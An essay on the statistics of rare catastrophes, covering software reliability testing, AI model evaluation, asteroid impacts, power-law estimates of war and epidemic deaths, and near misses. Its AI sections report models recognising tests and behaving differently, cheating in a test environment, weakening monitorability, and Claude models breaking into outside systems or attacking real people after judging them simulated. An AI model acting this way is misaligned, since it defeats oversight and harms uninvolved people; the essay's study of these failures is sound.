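Programmers correct the faults that testing reveals, so a program should improve as testing proceeds. Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment to examine how far this could reduce the failure rate. One program failed on 98% of inputs after its first correction and on only 0.08% after its sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the billion-to-one target once programmers had removed 23 bugs. But each remaining bug causes failures more rarely than the one before, and the 23rd would take about 340,000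 years to appear. For the six programs in the experiment, the projected wait for the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in a command-and-control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testing tends to find the faults that cause frequent failures first, leaving those that rarely cause one. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A correction can also introduce a new fault, so engineers cannot treat the hours that the old program ran as full evidence that the corrected one is reliable.

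Suppose, then, that the program has run without failure since its last correction. Littlewood and Strigini asked what this implies for someone who starts with no other information about its reliability. After a clean period of length *t*₀, the probability of a further clean period of length *t* is:

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 without failure is therefore only 50%. The chance of a further 9,000 is 10%, and the chance of a further billion is about one in a million. Other ways of representing ignorance give somewhat different figures, but Littlewood and Strigini argue that none can close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

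### Why separate versions fail together

Another way to avoid the long test is to combine several programs that are each only moderately reliable. Separate teams write three versions from the same specification, and the system uses the output that the majority agree on. Suppose each version fails on one input in a million. If they fail independently, at least two will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system handling one input a second would have about a one in 100 million chance of failing in an hour. If the versions do not fail independently, the chance could be from zero to about 1%.

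John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that versions of a program fail independently by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. On average, a version failed on 0.07% of the inputs. Versions failed together much more often than independence would predict, and Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. Other researchers got similar results, though some specialists disputed how much the experiments could prove.

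Engineers may be able to remove a common cause of failure such as a fuel supply shared by backup generators, but programs written for the same task share the difficulty of that task. Suppose 99% of inputs are easy and no version fails on them, while each version fails on a random tenth of the hard ones. Each version then fails on one input in 1,000. If their failures were independent across all inputs, a given pair would fail together on one in a million. Instead, the pair fails together on one in 10,000, a hundred times as often, even though neither team copied the other's mistakes.

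Littlewood and Strigini report that extra versions still made systems more reliable in experiments, but by much less than independence would imply. It is hard to show how much extra versions help when joint failures are very rare. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours and joint failures occur once in 10 million hours. A test lasting 100 years would probably reveal no joint failure. An engineer who took this as proof of independence would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of more than 300.

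### Evidence from the design

Engineers have reasons besides testing to trust a machine. They can build a bridge to bear far more than its expected load, or change a proven design in small steps. They also rely on established physical theory and on experience with similar products. In Bayesian terms, these reasons support a strong prior, which a modest test can then confirm. Highly reliable software also exists. Before a large outage in January 1990, the Bell telephone switches in the United States reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year.

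Littlewood and Strigini accept this reply in principle but doubt that it helps much with software. Overbuilding works for a bridge because the danger rises with the load, but software often fails on an odd combination of inputs, with no equivalent of a heavier load to guard against. Mathematical proof can rule out some faults, but it applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may leave out something that matters.

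A good record with earlier products gives only limited assurance about a new one. If a development method has succeeded in all *n* of its past projects, and an assessor had no initial view of the method, the probability that it succeeds next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Ten successes in ten projects still leave about an 8% chance that the next product falls short. This calculation also assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, and nobody had a good way to measure resemblance between programs.

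Combining the evidence from design, past projects and testing gives more confidence than any one of them, but in Littlewood and Strigini's analysis the gain is not dramatic. In their example, an engineer who wants even odds of a million hours without failure, but will test for only 1,000 hours, must more or less believe in those odds before the test begins. A claim of extreme reliability therefore depends almost entirely on the argument about the design. That may be acceptable where the theory is as good as it is for asteroid orbits, but it is a much weaker basis for confidence in a new kind of software.

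### When the first failure may be the last

In ordinary engineering, this gap is tolerable because accidents in service expose faults that testing missed. For an existential hazard, the evidence must exist before the first failure, and the acceptable probability of failure is presumably far lower than for an aircraft.

Evidence of safety also accumulates slowly when each trial is a year of the world's history. Ten years without a catastrophe from some new technology are compatible, at the 95% level, with a risk of up to 26% a year. Lowering that bound to one in a million a year would take 3 million years without a catastrophe. Running trials in parallel, as Butler and Finelli could imagine doing with 10,000 copies of a flight computer, can't shorten the wait because there is only one world to observe.

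Assessors therefore test substitutes, such as a vaccine in a trial, a missile without its warhead, or an AI model in a sandbox (an isolated computer environment). The result is informative only if the substitute resembles the real thing in the ways that affect whether it fails. Running millions of tests on an AI model is comparatively easy, so making the tests realistic may be harder than running enough of them.

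### Forecasting rare behaviour in AI models

Developers typically test an AI model on hundreds or thousands of queries, while people send deployed models billions a day, according to Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. If each of 100,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of producing dangerous instructions, the chance that at least one does so is about 63%.

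Their method gets more information from each test than a pass or a fail. A model may refuse a request 999 times in 1,000 and comply once, so a single refusal is weak evidence that it will always refuse. Jones and colleagues instead estimate each query's "elicitation probability", the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour. They take the ten highest values in the test set and look at how these rise as queries get rarer. Extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values, suggests that −ln(−ln *p*), where *p* is the elicitation probability, will rise in a nearly straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of queries. Extending the line forecasts the elicitation probability of the worst query in a much larger set.

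The method was tested on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000. Of these forecasts, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. In a broader set of tests on the single worst query, the method underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. Some errors were large, and the average error, measured on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of about 50.

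This method improves on counting failures because it can warn of a behaviour before it appears in an ordinary test. However, the forecasts covered at most about a thousand times as many queries as the test set. A developer who tested 1,000 queries could therefore forecast for about a million, which is still far fewer than the model would receive in a day. The method also assumes that the test queries come from the same distribution as the real ones, and the simulated attackers in the misuse tests did not adapt to the model's answers. If a behaviour appears only in circumstances missing from the tests, the results may show no trend from which to forecast it.

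### When a model can tell that it is being tested

A turbine runs the same way whether or not it is being inspected, but an AI model can detect signs that its situation is artificial and may act differently as a result. A safe model would be expected to behave well in a test, but so would a model that behaves well only when it detects signs of one.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests leading AI models before their release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute anticipated. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was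 being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

A model may suspect that it is being tested without changing its behaviour. But suppose, for illustration, that a model suspects 96% of tests and always behaves well when it does. Of 3 million clean trials, only 120,000 would then be evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. The upper bound on its failure rate in those cases would rise from one in a million to one in 40,000. If it recognised every test, no number of clean trials would bound that rate.

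Testers often check a model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects it is being tested, but this check is becoming less reliable. 凤凰网科技 reports that AISI found OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing down any steps, problems that would take a strong mathematics student about 40 minutes. For earlier models, the limit was problems that would take the student about six minutes. A model that can do this might also recognise a test without showing it in writing.

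The effect on behaviour varies between models. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment where it could cheat. Adding a line that described the environment as part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour cut the cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same line cut the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment in one environment, and peralice calls the results tentative.

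OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a gap in the opposite direction in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. All six models they compared did worse in safety tests than in similar situations in real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Correct information about the test's purpose substantially improved a model's results, while incorrect information worsened them. This may also explain peralice's result, since the added line hinted at what the benchmark measured.

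A developer therefore cannot correct for test awareness by assuming that real behaviour will be somewhat worse. Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 found signs in 43% of transcripts that the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that the company gave little indication of how much, or in which direction, this changed the model's behaviour. Without that information, outsiders can hardly tell how far to discount the results. Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, had the same difficulty with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. According to the system card, quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Apollo found no egregious misbehaviour, but the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo thought it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial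 further experiments.

Models also make the reverse mistake and treat real situations as tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Four in 481 million is not a meaningful failure rate, because the search deliberately included a great many transcripts with no sign of internet access.

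In a separate incident in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had no part in an AISI test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence of a fault even when a model's reasoning suggests it thought nothing was real.

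## Estimating rare catastrophes from past events

Even when nobody can test a hazard, analysts may be able to estimate its risk from smaller disasters of the same kind, long periods without a disaster, or near misses. Because the historical record includes no existential catastrophe, these estimates depend on assumptions about how the past relates to the worst case. Those assumptions are safest for asteroid impacts, because astronomers understand how asteroids move and can look for the next impact directly.

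### Counting asteroids

Craters record impacts going back hundreds of millions of years. Erosion and the movement of the continents have erased most of the Earth's, so geologists also count those on the Moon. Telescopes show which asteroids could hit in the future. Surveys have found more than 42,000 near-Earth asteroids, whose orbits bring them close to ours. *From Earth's Harshest Landscapes to Lunar Horizons* (2026) gives the share found so far:

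| Diameter | Damage from an impact | Average time between impacts | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1 km | Global catastrophe | 100,000 to 1 million years | About 95% |
| 140 m to 1 km | A region or a continent | About 10,000 years | About 40% |
| Under 140 m | Up to a city | Decades to centuries | About 10% of those over 45 m |

Congress ordered NASA to find 90% of near-Earth asteroids 140 metres or larger by 2020. According to NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025), astronomers had found 11,373 asteroids of that size, and an estimated 14,000 remained.

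Astronomers can estimate how many asteroids remain undiscovered by checking how often a survey detects ones already in the catalogue. If 19 of every 20 large asteroids it detects are already known, the catalogue is probably about 95% complete. Faint or awkwardly placed asteroids are harder to find, so they correct for this with models of the whole population.

Nugent, Andersen and colleagues (2025), in *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context*, used one such model to estimate an impact rate. They simulated the orbits of 5 million asteroids of about 140 metres or more for 150 years. Three hit the Earth, a rate of four in a billion per asteroid per year. With an estimated 22,800 real asteroids of that size, this implies an impact about every 11,000 years.

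A rate based on only three hits is uncertain. Nugent and colleagues gauge this uncertainty by calculating the rates that two or four hits would have implied, but a 95% confidence interval is wider, from about one impact in 4,000 years to one in 50,000. A 1958 estimate was one in 22,000 years, and two recent estimates are one in 25,000. Because the estimates have changed so little as the catalogue has grown, Nugent and colleagues infer that undiscovered asteroids have orbits like those of known ones. Objects from outside the solar system may be an exception, but astronomers had found only two when the paper was written.

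Finding an asteroid also reduces the estimated risk if astronomers calculate that it will miss the Earth. If objects over 1 km strike every 500,000 years on average, the chance of an impact in a given century is 1 in 5,000. If astronomers have found 95% of these objects and none of those will hit in the coming century, only the undiscovered 5% pose a risk, and the chance falls to 1 in 100,000.

### The rise and fall of 2024 YR4

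On 27 December 2024, a survey telescope in Chile discovered 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 metres across. Monitoring centres soon calculated that it might hit the Earth on 22 December 2032. By late January the probability had passed 1%. NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) reports a peak of 3.1% on 18 February, the highest NASA had ever recorded for an object of this size or larger. New observations cut the probability to 1.5% the next day and 0.28% the day after, and it soon fell to 0.004%.

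Such a rise and sudden fall is normal. Early observations leave a wide range of places where the asteroid could be on the day of the possible impact, and the impact probability is roughly the share of that range that the Earth covers. If the range is 100 times as wide as the Earth, the probability is about 1%. If better observations narrow the range to 33 times the Earth's width and the Earth is still inside it, the probability rises to about 3%. The European Space Agency explained at the time that the probability drops quickly to zero once the Earth is outside the range (ESA, 2025).

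The 3.1% estimate may have been accurate even though it later fell to zero. If astronomers' 3% estimates are accurate, about 97 of every 100 asteroids with that estimate will miss. Astronomers could find out within weeks whether this one would miss, but someone who gives a 3% chance of nuclear war in a decade has no comparable way to find out in advance whether the war will happen.

*Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, 2026) describes how observers needed ever larger telescopes as the asteroid faded. A full moon interrupted observations for about a week. In the previous comparable alarm, in 2004, the estimated chance that the much larger asteroid Apophis would hit Earth briefly reached almost 3%. Astronomers then found Apophis in archived images taken three months before its discovery, and the extra data ruled out the impact.

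The asteroid 2024 YR4 still had a 4% chance of hitting the Moon when it became too faint to track. Astronomers found it again with the James Webb Space Telescope in February 2026. In *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact*, de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues (2026) calculate that it will pass about 22,900 km from the Moon's centre in 2032 and exclude any impact on the Earth for the next 100 years. They expect new surveys to find many small asteroids that fade before ground-based telescopes can determine their orbits precisely.

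### Two scales for comparing impacts

Astronomers use the Torino Scale to tell the public about such threats. It runs from 0 to 10 and combines the likelihood of a collision with its consequences. 2024 YR4 peaked at level 3, which means at least a 1% chance of localised destruction. Level 10 means that a collision is certain and may threaten civilisation.

Specialists also use a second scale, which takes account of the time remaining. *The Palermo Technical Impact Hazard Scale* defines it as:

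Palermo value = log₁₀ [*p* / (*f* × *t*)], where *f* = 0.03 × *E*^(−4/5)

Here *p* is the asteroid's impact probability, *t* is the number of years until the possible impact, *E* is its energy in megatons of TNT, and *f* is the yearly chance of an impact at least that powerful from any asteroid. A value of 0 means the asteroid is as likely to hit as all others of its size or larger combined over the same period, and a value of 2 means it is 100 times as likely.

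Assuming an impact energy of about 8 megatons for 2024 YR4, *f* is about 0.0057 a year, or 4.5% over the 7.8 years between the peak and the possible impact. The asteroid's peak impact probability of 3.1% gives a Palermo value of about −0.16. So even at its peak, it posed slightly less risk than the background risk, which few people were worrying about, from objects of at least its size.

### Moving an asteroid

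In September 2022, NASA crashed its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 170 metres wide that orbits a larger one, Didymos. The crash shortened Dimorphos's orbit of about 12 hours by 33 minutes. In March 2026, NASA reported that the crash had also shortened the pair's 770-day orbit around the Sun by 0.15 seconds. The debris thrown off by the crash roughly doubled the push that the spacecraft alone would have given.

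Dimorphos's speed changed by only about 2.6 millimetres a second. By a standard approximation, a lone asteroid given the same push would drift about 250 km a year off its original path. Moving it by the radius of the Earth would take about 25 years, so finding a dangerous asteroid early matters at least as much as being able to hit it. A faster or heavier spacecraft could shorten this time, but the result also depends on the asteroid. *Direct detection of an asteroid's heliocentric deflection* (2026) estimates that the spacecraft's push was multiplied by 2.0, give or take 0.3, for this loosely packed pile of rubble, but a solid rock might respond differently.

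A successful test also does not mean that a defence is ready for use. The Washington Times (2026) reported in February that there was still no way to deflect an asteroid that threatened the Earth. NASA is building an infrared space telescope, NEO Surveyor, to find asteroids too dark for ordinary telescopes. In 2025, it expected to launch the telescope no earlier than September 2027.

### Extending the curve from small disasters to large ones

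The background rate in the Palermo formula is a power law, in which each tenfold increase in energy makes an impact about six times rarer. Researchers fit the same kind of curve to wars, terrorist attacks and epidemics, where nobody can track the next disaster as astronomers track an asteroid. In its simplest form, the probability that an event kills more than *x* people is:

*P*(more than *x* deaths) = (*m* / *x*)^*α*

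The smallest event counted kills *m* people, and the exponent *α* determines how quickly larger events become rare. If *α* is 0.5, each tenfold increase in deaths makes an event about three times rarer. Curves with low exponents are heavy-tailed, meaning extreme events are common enough to account for most of the average or total harm.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, used this formula to estimate the risk of extinction from biological weapons. For terrorism with biological or chemical weapons, they took an exponent of 0.5 from earlier work and set *m* at one death. The chance that an attack kills more than 5 billion people is then:

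(1 / 5,000,000,000)^0.5 ≈ 0.000014

They assumed one attack a year and guessed that one in ten of these extreme attacks would eventually lead to extinction, for instance through the breakdown of society. This gives a yearly risk of 1.4 in a million.

One estimate of the extinction risk from biological warfare uses a power law with an exponent of 0.41, based on 97 wars between 1820 and 1997. Under this power law, about one war in 10,000 would kill more than 5 billion people. If a new war starts every two years, biological weapons are the cause of one in ten of these extreme wars, and one in ten of those leads to extinction, the yearly risk is about 5 in 10 million.

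The answer depends heavily on the exponent. *Fat tailed distributions for deaths in conflicts and disasters* (2016) fits power laws to three datasets on war deaths, and its exponents are equivalent to 0.54, 0.63 and 0.64 in the formula above. The table shows the same calculation for these exponents and for Millett and Snyder-Beattie's 0.41.

| Period covered by the data | Exponent | Chance that a war kills more than 5 billion people |
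|---|---|---|
| 1820–1997 | 0.41 | 1 in 9,500 |
| 1946–2008 | 0.54 | 1 in 170,000 |
| 1816–2007 | 0.63 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 1989–2014 | 0.64 | 1 in 1.6 million |

The data sets for 1820–1997 and 1816–2007 cover nearly the same period, but the estimates based on them differ by a factor of about 140. Changing the exponent by 0.1 changes the result about ninefold, because the exponent applies across almost ten orders of magnitude, from one death to 5 billion.

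The estimate also depends on where the curve starts. Researchers often count a conflict as a war only if it causes at least 1,000 battle deaths. If the curve with exponent 0.41 starts at 1,000 deaths instead of one, the chance that a war kills more than 5 billion people is 17 times higher.

### Two curves through the same epidemics

An exponent is meaningful only if the data follow a power law, which can be hard to establish. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, studied 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed at least 1,000 people. The median toll was 76,000, but the mean was 4.9 million because a few epidemics killed far more people than the rest. They concluded that the tail was heavy enough for the average toll to appear infinite, although it must be finite because no epidemic can kill more people than exist.

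They transformed the data in a way that mapped the world's population to infinity, fitted a curve to the transformed tolls, and converted the result back. For epidemics that kill more than 200,000 people, this gives an average toll of 20.1 million, compared with 13.9 million in the historical record. Averaging past epidemics would therefore understate the danger, because the worst possible epidemic has probably not happened yet.

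Corral (2020), in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, reanalysed the same epidemics and found that a log-normal curve fitted them as well as a power law. A log-normal curve also has a heavy tail, but it falls faster than a power law at the extreme. Corral's fitted power law implies that about one in 100 epidemics with at least 1,000 deaths would kill 5 billion people or more, compared with about one in 1,800 under the fitted log-normal. Neither calculation limits deaths to the size of the world's population. The data cannot show which estimate is closer to the truth, because no epidemic on record killed more than about 140 million people.

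The record also has many gaps. It contains only one epidemic between 735 and 1485, the Black Death, but about one every two years since 2000. Historians are more likely to have missed small outbreaks than large ones, so the record may overstate the share of epidemics that were large. The fitted curves were similar when Corral used only epidemics from 1485 to 2000, but small outbreaks may be missing from those centuries too.

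Records of wars have similar gaps. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) covers 565 conflicts since the first century, including the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China. That rebellion supposedly killed 13 million people, but the true number could be a tenth of that. Historians also group many separate campaigns under names such as the Mongol invasions, so some of the largest events may not have been single wars. Cirillo and Taleb varied the death tolls and removed some conflicts, and their conclusion about the tail held even without a third of the data. This is good evidence that random errors are not producing the heavy tail, though it cannot exclude a consistent bias in which wars historians recorded.

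### When the past stops being a guide

A power law assumes that the processes that make disasters worse work the same way at every size, so each tenfold increase in size makes a disaster rarer by the same factor. This assumption can fail even for a well-understood hazard such as asteroid impacts. In the rounded figures from Willis and colleagues, an impact by a 300-metre object is 1,000 times rarer than one by a 30-metre object, but an impact by a 3,000-metre object is only another 100 times rarer. Extending the first trend would give a 3,000-metre impact every 100 million years, while the estimate is every 10 million.

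A power law could overestimate or underestimate how often the deadliest epidemics occur. Millett and Snyder-Beattie point out that to kill everyone, a pathogen would have to reach remote populations, overcome rare genetic resistance and evade countermeasures. There is also often an evolutionary trade-off between how deadly a pathogen is and how well it spreads. All this suggests that the deadliest natural epidemics are rarer than a power law implies. But a very large epidemic might also disrupt food supplies and hospitals, killing many people who never caught the disease.

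The process that produces catastrophes can also change over time. Cirillo and Taleb found no trend in the frequency of large wars over the past 500 years and argued that this counts against the claim that war is in decline. But the lack of a trend is only weak evidence that nothing has changed. If wars on the scale of the world wars occurred at random, on average once a century, an 80-year period would have about a 45% chance of containing none. Nuclear weapons have certainly increased the number of people a war could kill, but a few decades without such a war cannot show whether they have also made one less likely.

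Biotechnology may change the curve even more. Millett and Snyder-Beattie acknowledge that their historical estimates leave out technology that would let many more people make advanced biological weapons, which they consider the main source of future risk. Better vaccines and disease surveillance could lower the risk. Millett and Snyder-Beattie use the extrapolation only for comparisons to within an order of magnitude, and say their estimates could still be off by many orders of magnitude. A power law can help check a claim that a catastrophe is nearly impossible, but the yearly figures are too uncertain to use as a forecast.

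### What humanity's survival says about natural risks

Humanity's own age gives an estimate that does not depend on the sizes of past disasters. Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall used it in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (2019). Humans have existed for at least 200,000 years. If natural extinction has a constant yearly probability *r*, the chance of surviving for *T* years is approximately:

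*e*^(−*rT*)

If the risk of human extinction from natural causes were one in 14,000 a year, the chance of surviving 200,000 years would be less than one in a million, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. At one in 87,000 a year, the chance would be 10%. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall therefore conclude that the true rate is probably below one in 87,000. Using the roughly two-million-year record of the genus *Homo*, they get a tighter limit of one in 870,000, though this assumes that the survival of earlier human species is relevant to ours.

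The bound covers every natural hazard at once, including ones nobody has thought of, which is a great advantage over a fault tree. The rate is also consistent with how long mammal species typically last.

However, the bound applies only to extinction. A volcanic eruption that hunter-gatherers could survive might still destroy a civilisation that depends on harvests and trade. The bound also assumes that people today are no more vulnerable to natural hazards than their ancestors were. This might not hold for pandemics, since people now live closer together and travel further, although they also have medicine.

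Humanity's long survival is no evidence that new technologies are safe, because our ancestors never faced them. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years, and surviving that long rules out only an extinction risk above about 3.6% a year, at the 95% confidence level. Humanity's 200,000 years of survival put the equivalent limit for natural extinction at about one in 67,000 a year, over 2,000 times lower.

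### Disasters that leave nobody to record them

Another objection to using survival as evidence is that people can study their history only if their ancestors survived it, so the worst disasters may be missing from every record. This bias is an observer selection effect. Researchers sometimes call the missing part of the record the "anthropic shadow".

Suppose 100 inhabited planets each have a 50% chance of a disaster over some period, and a population hit by the disaster has a 10% chance of surviving. On average, 50 planets escape the disaster and all their populations survive. The other 50 are hit, and five of their populations survive. Of the 55 surviving populations, only five, or 9%, will find a disaster in their past, although the true chance was 50%.

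Ćirković (2007), in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*, derives the general result from Bayes' theorem. If the disaster has probability *P*, and observers survive it with probability *Q*, then:

*P*(disaster in the past, given survival) = *PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*)

The numerator is the chance that the disaster happens and observers survive it. The denominator is the total chance that observers survive, whether or not the disaster happens. If the disaster has a probability *P* of 0.5 and observers have a probability *Q* of 0.1 of surviving it, the result is 0.05 / 0.55, or about 9%. An observer who took 9% as the true risk would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5.

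The effect is small for disasters that nearly everyone survives. If *Q* is 0.9, survivors find the disaster in their past 47% of the time, close to the true 50%. If *Q* is zero, they never find it, whatever the true risk. The effect therefore hardly distorts the record of influenza pandemics, but it could make records of events that nearly ended humanity seriously misleading. Beard and colleagues point out that most estimates of existential risk ignore the effect.

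### Evidence that the effect cannot hide

One way around the problem is to look for evidence in places where a disaster would not have removed the observers. Craters on the Moon are an example, since an impact there would have left life on Earth unharmed. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, note that the planets from Mercury to Neptune have all survived for 4.6 billion years. If some cosmic process regularly turned planets into black holes, at least one would probably be missing.

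This approach fails for vacuum decay, a disaster in which empty space itself would change into a different state. The change would spread at the speed of light, so nobody could see it coming or see what it had done elsewhere. Tegmark and Bostrom set a limit on its frequency too, using the date at which the Earth formed, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If such disasters were frequent, most regions of space would be destroyed early, and nearly all observers would live on planets that formed much earlier than ours. Tegmark and Bostrom used a model of when habitable planets form to calculate how unlikely the Earth's late formation would be at different rates of destruction.

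Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) conclude, with 99.9% confidence, that a disaster that would permanently destroy or sterilise a planet like the Earth occurs less than about once in a billion years. The limit covers only disasters whose frequency does not depend on human activity. Physicists have used it to assess the risk from particle colliders, whose collisions also occur in nature. It does not apply to pandemics, nuclear war or other hazards that people create, or to natural disasters that would kill everyone but leave other life.

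### Whether survival is ordinary evidence

Some philosophers, including Teruji Thomas in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), deny that the historical record is biased in the way Ćirković describes. They accept that the formula correctly describes what survivors will find, but argue that survivors should also treat their own survival as evidence. Survival is more likely if the risk is low, so it should lower their estimate of the risk, as any other fortunate outcome would.

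To illustrate the disagreement with numbers, suppose there are 1,000 "dangerous" planets, where the disaster has a 50% chance of happening, and 1,000 "quiet" ones, where the chance is 5%. On both kinds, one population in ten survives the disaster. On average, 500 dangerous planets and 950 quiet ones will be inhabited and have no disaster in their past. If all you know is that you live on one of these 1,450 planets, the chance that yours is dangerous is about 34%.

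Someone who takes survival for granted compares only the survivors. Among those on dangerous planets, 91% have a clean record, compared with 99.5% on quiet ones. A clean record is therefore weak evidence, and it lowers the chance of being on a dangerous planet only from 50% to 48%. The 34% and 48% estimates differ because 955 quiet planets but only 550 dangerous ones still have people on them. Thomas's side counts that difference in survival as evidence, while the other side treats it as irrelevant because observers could not have found themselves dead.

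The philosopher John Leslie's story of a firing squad supports the first view. Fifty marksmen aim at a prisoner and all miss. It seems much more sensible for the prisoner to suspect that they missed on purpose than to say that there is nothing to explain because a dead prisoner would not be wondering about it. If survival can be evidence about marksmen, it is hard to see why it could not be evidence about asteroids or volcanoes.

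A defender of the selection effect can reply that the universe may be so large that some observers would survive somewhere at almost any level of risk, in which case the fact that somebody survived tells us little. This reply works only if that fact is all we know. We also know that life survived on this particular planet, which was less likely if planets like it are dangerous. Philosophers dispute whether we may use this more specific fact when reasoning from our own existence, and more geological data could not resolve the dispute.

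The dispute makes little difference to some of the main results. Life has survived on Earth for nearly 4 billion years. If that counts as ordinary evidence, the 95% upper limit on the rate of planet-sterilising disasters is about one in 1.3 billion years. Tegmark and Bostrom's method, which is designed to avoid the bias, gives one in 2.5 billion years at the same confidence level. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall likewise argue that survivorship bias is unlikely to change their limits on human extinction. The dispute matters more when an assessor has only Earth's history as evidence and the disaster would probably have prevented humans from existing.

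### Learning from near misses

A near miss is an event that could have become a disaster but did not. Beard and colleagues describe a proposal by the risk analyst Gordon Woo to study what might have happened in such cases, because very rare events are likely to be underrepresented in the historical record. For example, a century without a disaster suggests a higher risk if it included five near misses than if it included none.

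Estimating the rate of a catastrophe from near misses works well when analysts can calculate how near each miss was. In the year to August 2025, by NASA's count, 172 known asteroids passed closer to the Earth than the Moon. A circle reaching out to the Moon has about 3,640 times the area of the Earth's disc. If asteroids cross that circle at random, 172 crossings a year imply about 0.047 impacts a year, or one every 21 years. The Earth's gravity and undetected asteroids would raise this rate somewhat. Most of these objects are small, so this is not an estimate of catastrophic impacts, but it shows that analysts can estimate an impact rate from a single year in which no impact occurred.

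The reactor precursor studies described earlier follow the same logic, because engineers know from experience roughly how often the remaining safeguards would have failed. Nuclear false alarms are much harder to convert into a probability. In November 1979, American warning screens showed a massive Soviet missile attack because a training scenario had got onto a live computer. Officers checked the satellites and radars, which showed no missiles, and called off the alert within minutes. In June 1980, a faulty computer chip caused more false warnings. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles after sunlight reflected off high clouds. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, judged the report false, partly because a real attack would probably have involved far more missiles.

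If there were five alarms this serious in 50 years and each had a 1% chance of causing a nuclear war, the average risk from them was 0.1% a year. If each had a 10% chance, it was 1% a year, and if each had a one in 10,000 chance, it was 0.001%. Five alarms without a war are too few to determine which is right, since they are compatible, at the 95% level, with a chance of war as high as 45% each time. Analysts therefore need a model of what leaders and officers would have done next, and nobody can test that model the way engineers test a pump.

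### Fragile systems or working safeguards?

Experts disagree about what such incidents show. *Too Close for Comfort* (2014), a report from the research institute Chatham House, examined 13 cases in which nuclear weapons might have been used and found that individual judgement, sometimes in defiance of the rules, had prevented disaster on several occasions. A different officer might have acted differently. Bruno Tertrais, in *"On the Brink"—Really?* (2017), reviewed similar history and attributed the absence of nuclear use to prudence and effective controls rather than luck. On that reading, sensitive warning systems should be expected to produce false alarms, and the checks that caught them worked.

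Both can be partly right, because each false alarm shows that alarms happen, which raises the estimated risk, and that the safeguards held, which lowers the estimated chance that the next alarm leads to war. Which effect is larger depends on what the analyst believed beforehand. Someone who expected one alarm in 1,000 years, with a 10% chance of war from each, should be very worried to learn of five in 50 years. That is 100 times the frequency they expected, and five harmless outcomes are not surprising when each alarm has only a 10% chance of leading to war. Someone who expected an alarm every year, again with a 10% chance of war, should be reassured to learn that 50 in a row had ended harmlessly, because the chance of such a run would be only about 0.5% if their estimate were right.

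The details of an incident can also help analysts distinguish a working safeguard from good luck. In 1979, officers checked the warning against separate sensors, as the system's designers intended. The faulty computer did not affect those sensors, so the check is good evidence of a working safeguard. In 1983, much more depended on Petrov's judgement, although his superiors would also have had to believe the warning and order a launch. Analysts can usefully ask which barriers remained, whether they were independent of the original fault, and how often similar barriers have failed elsewhere.

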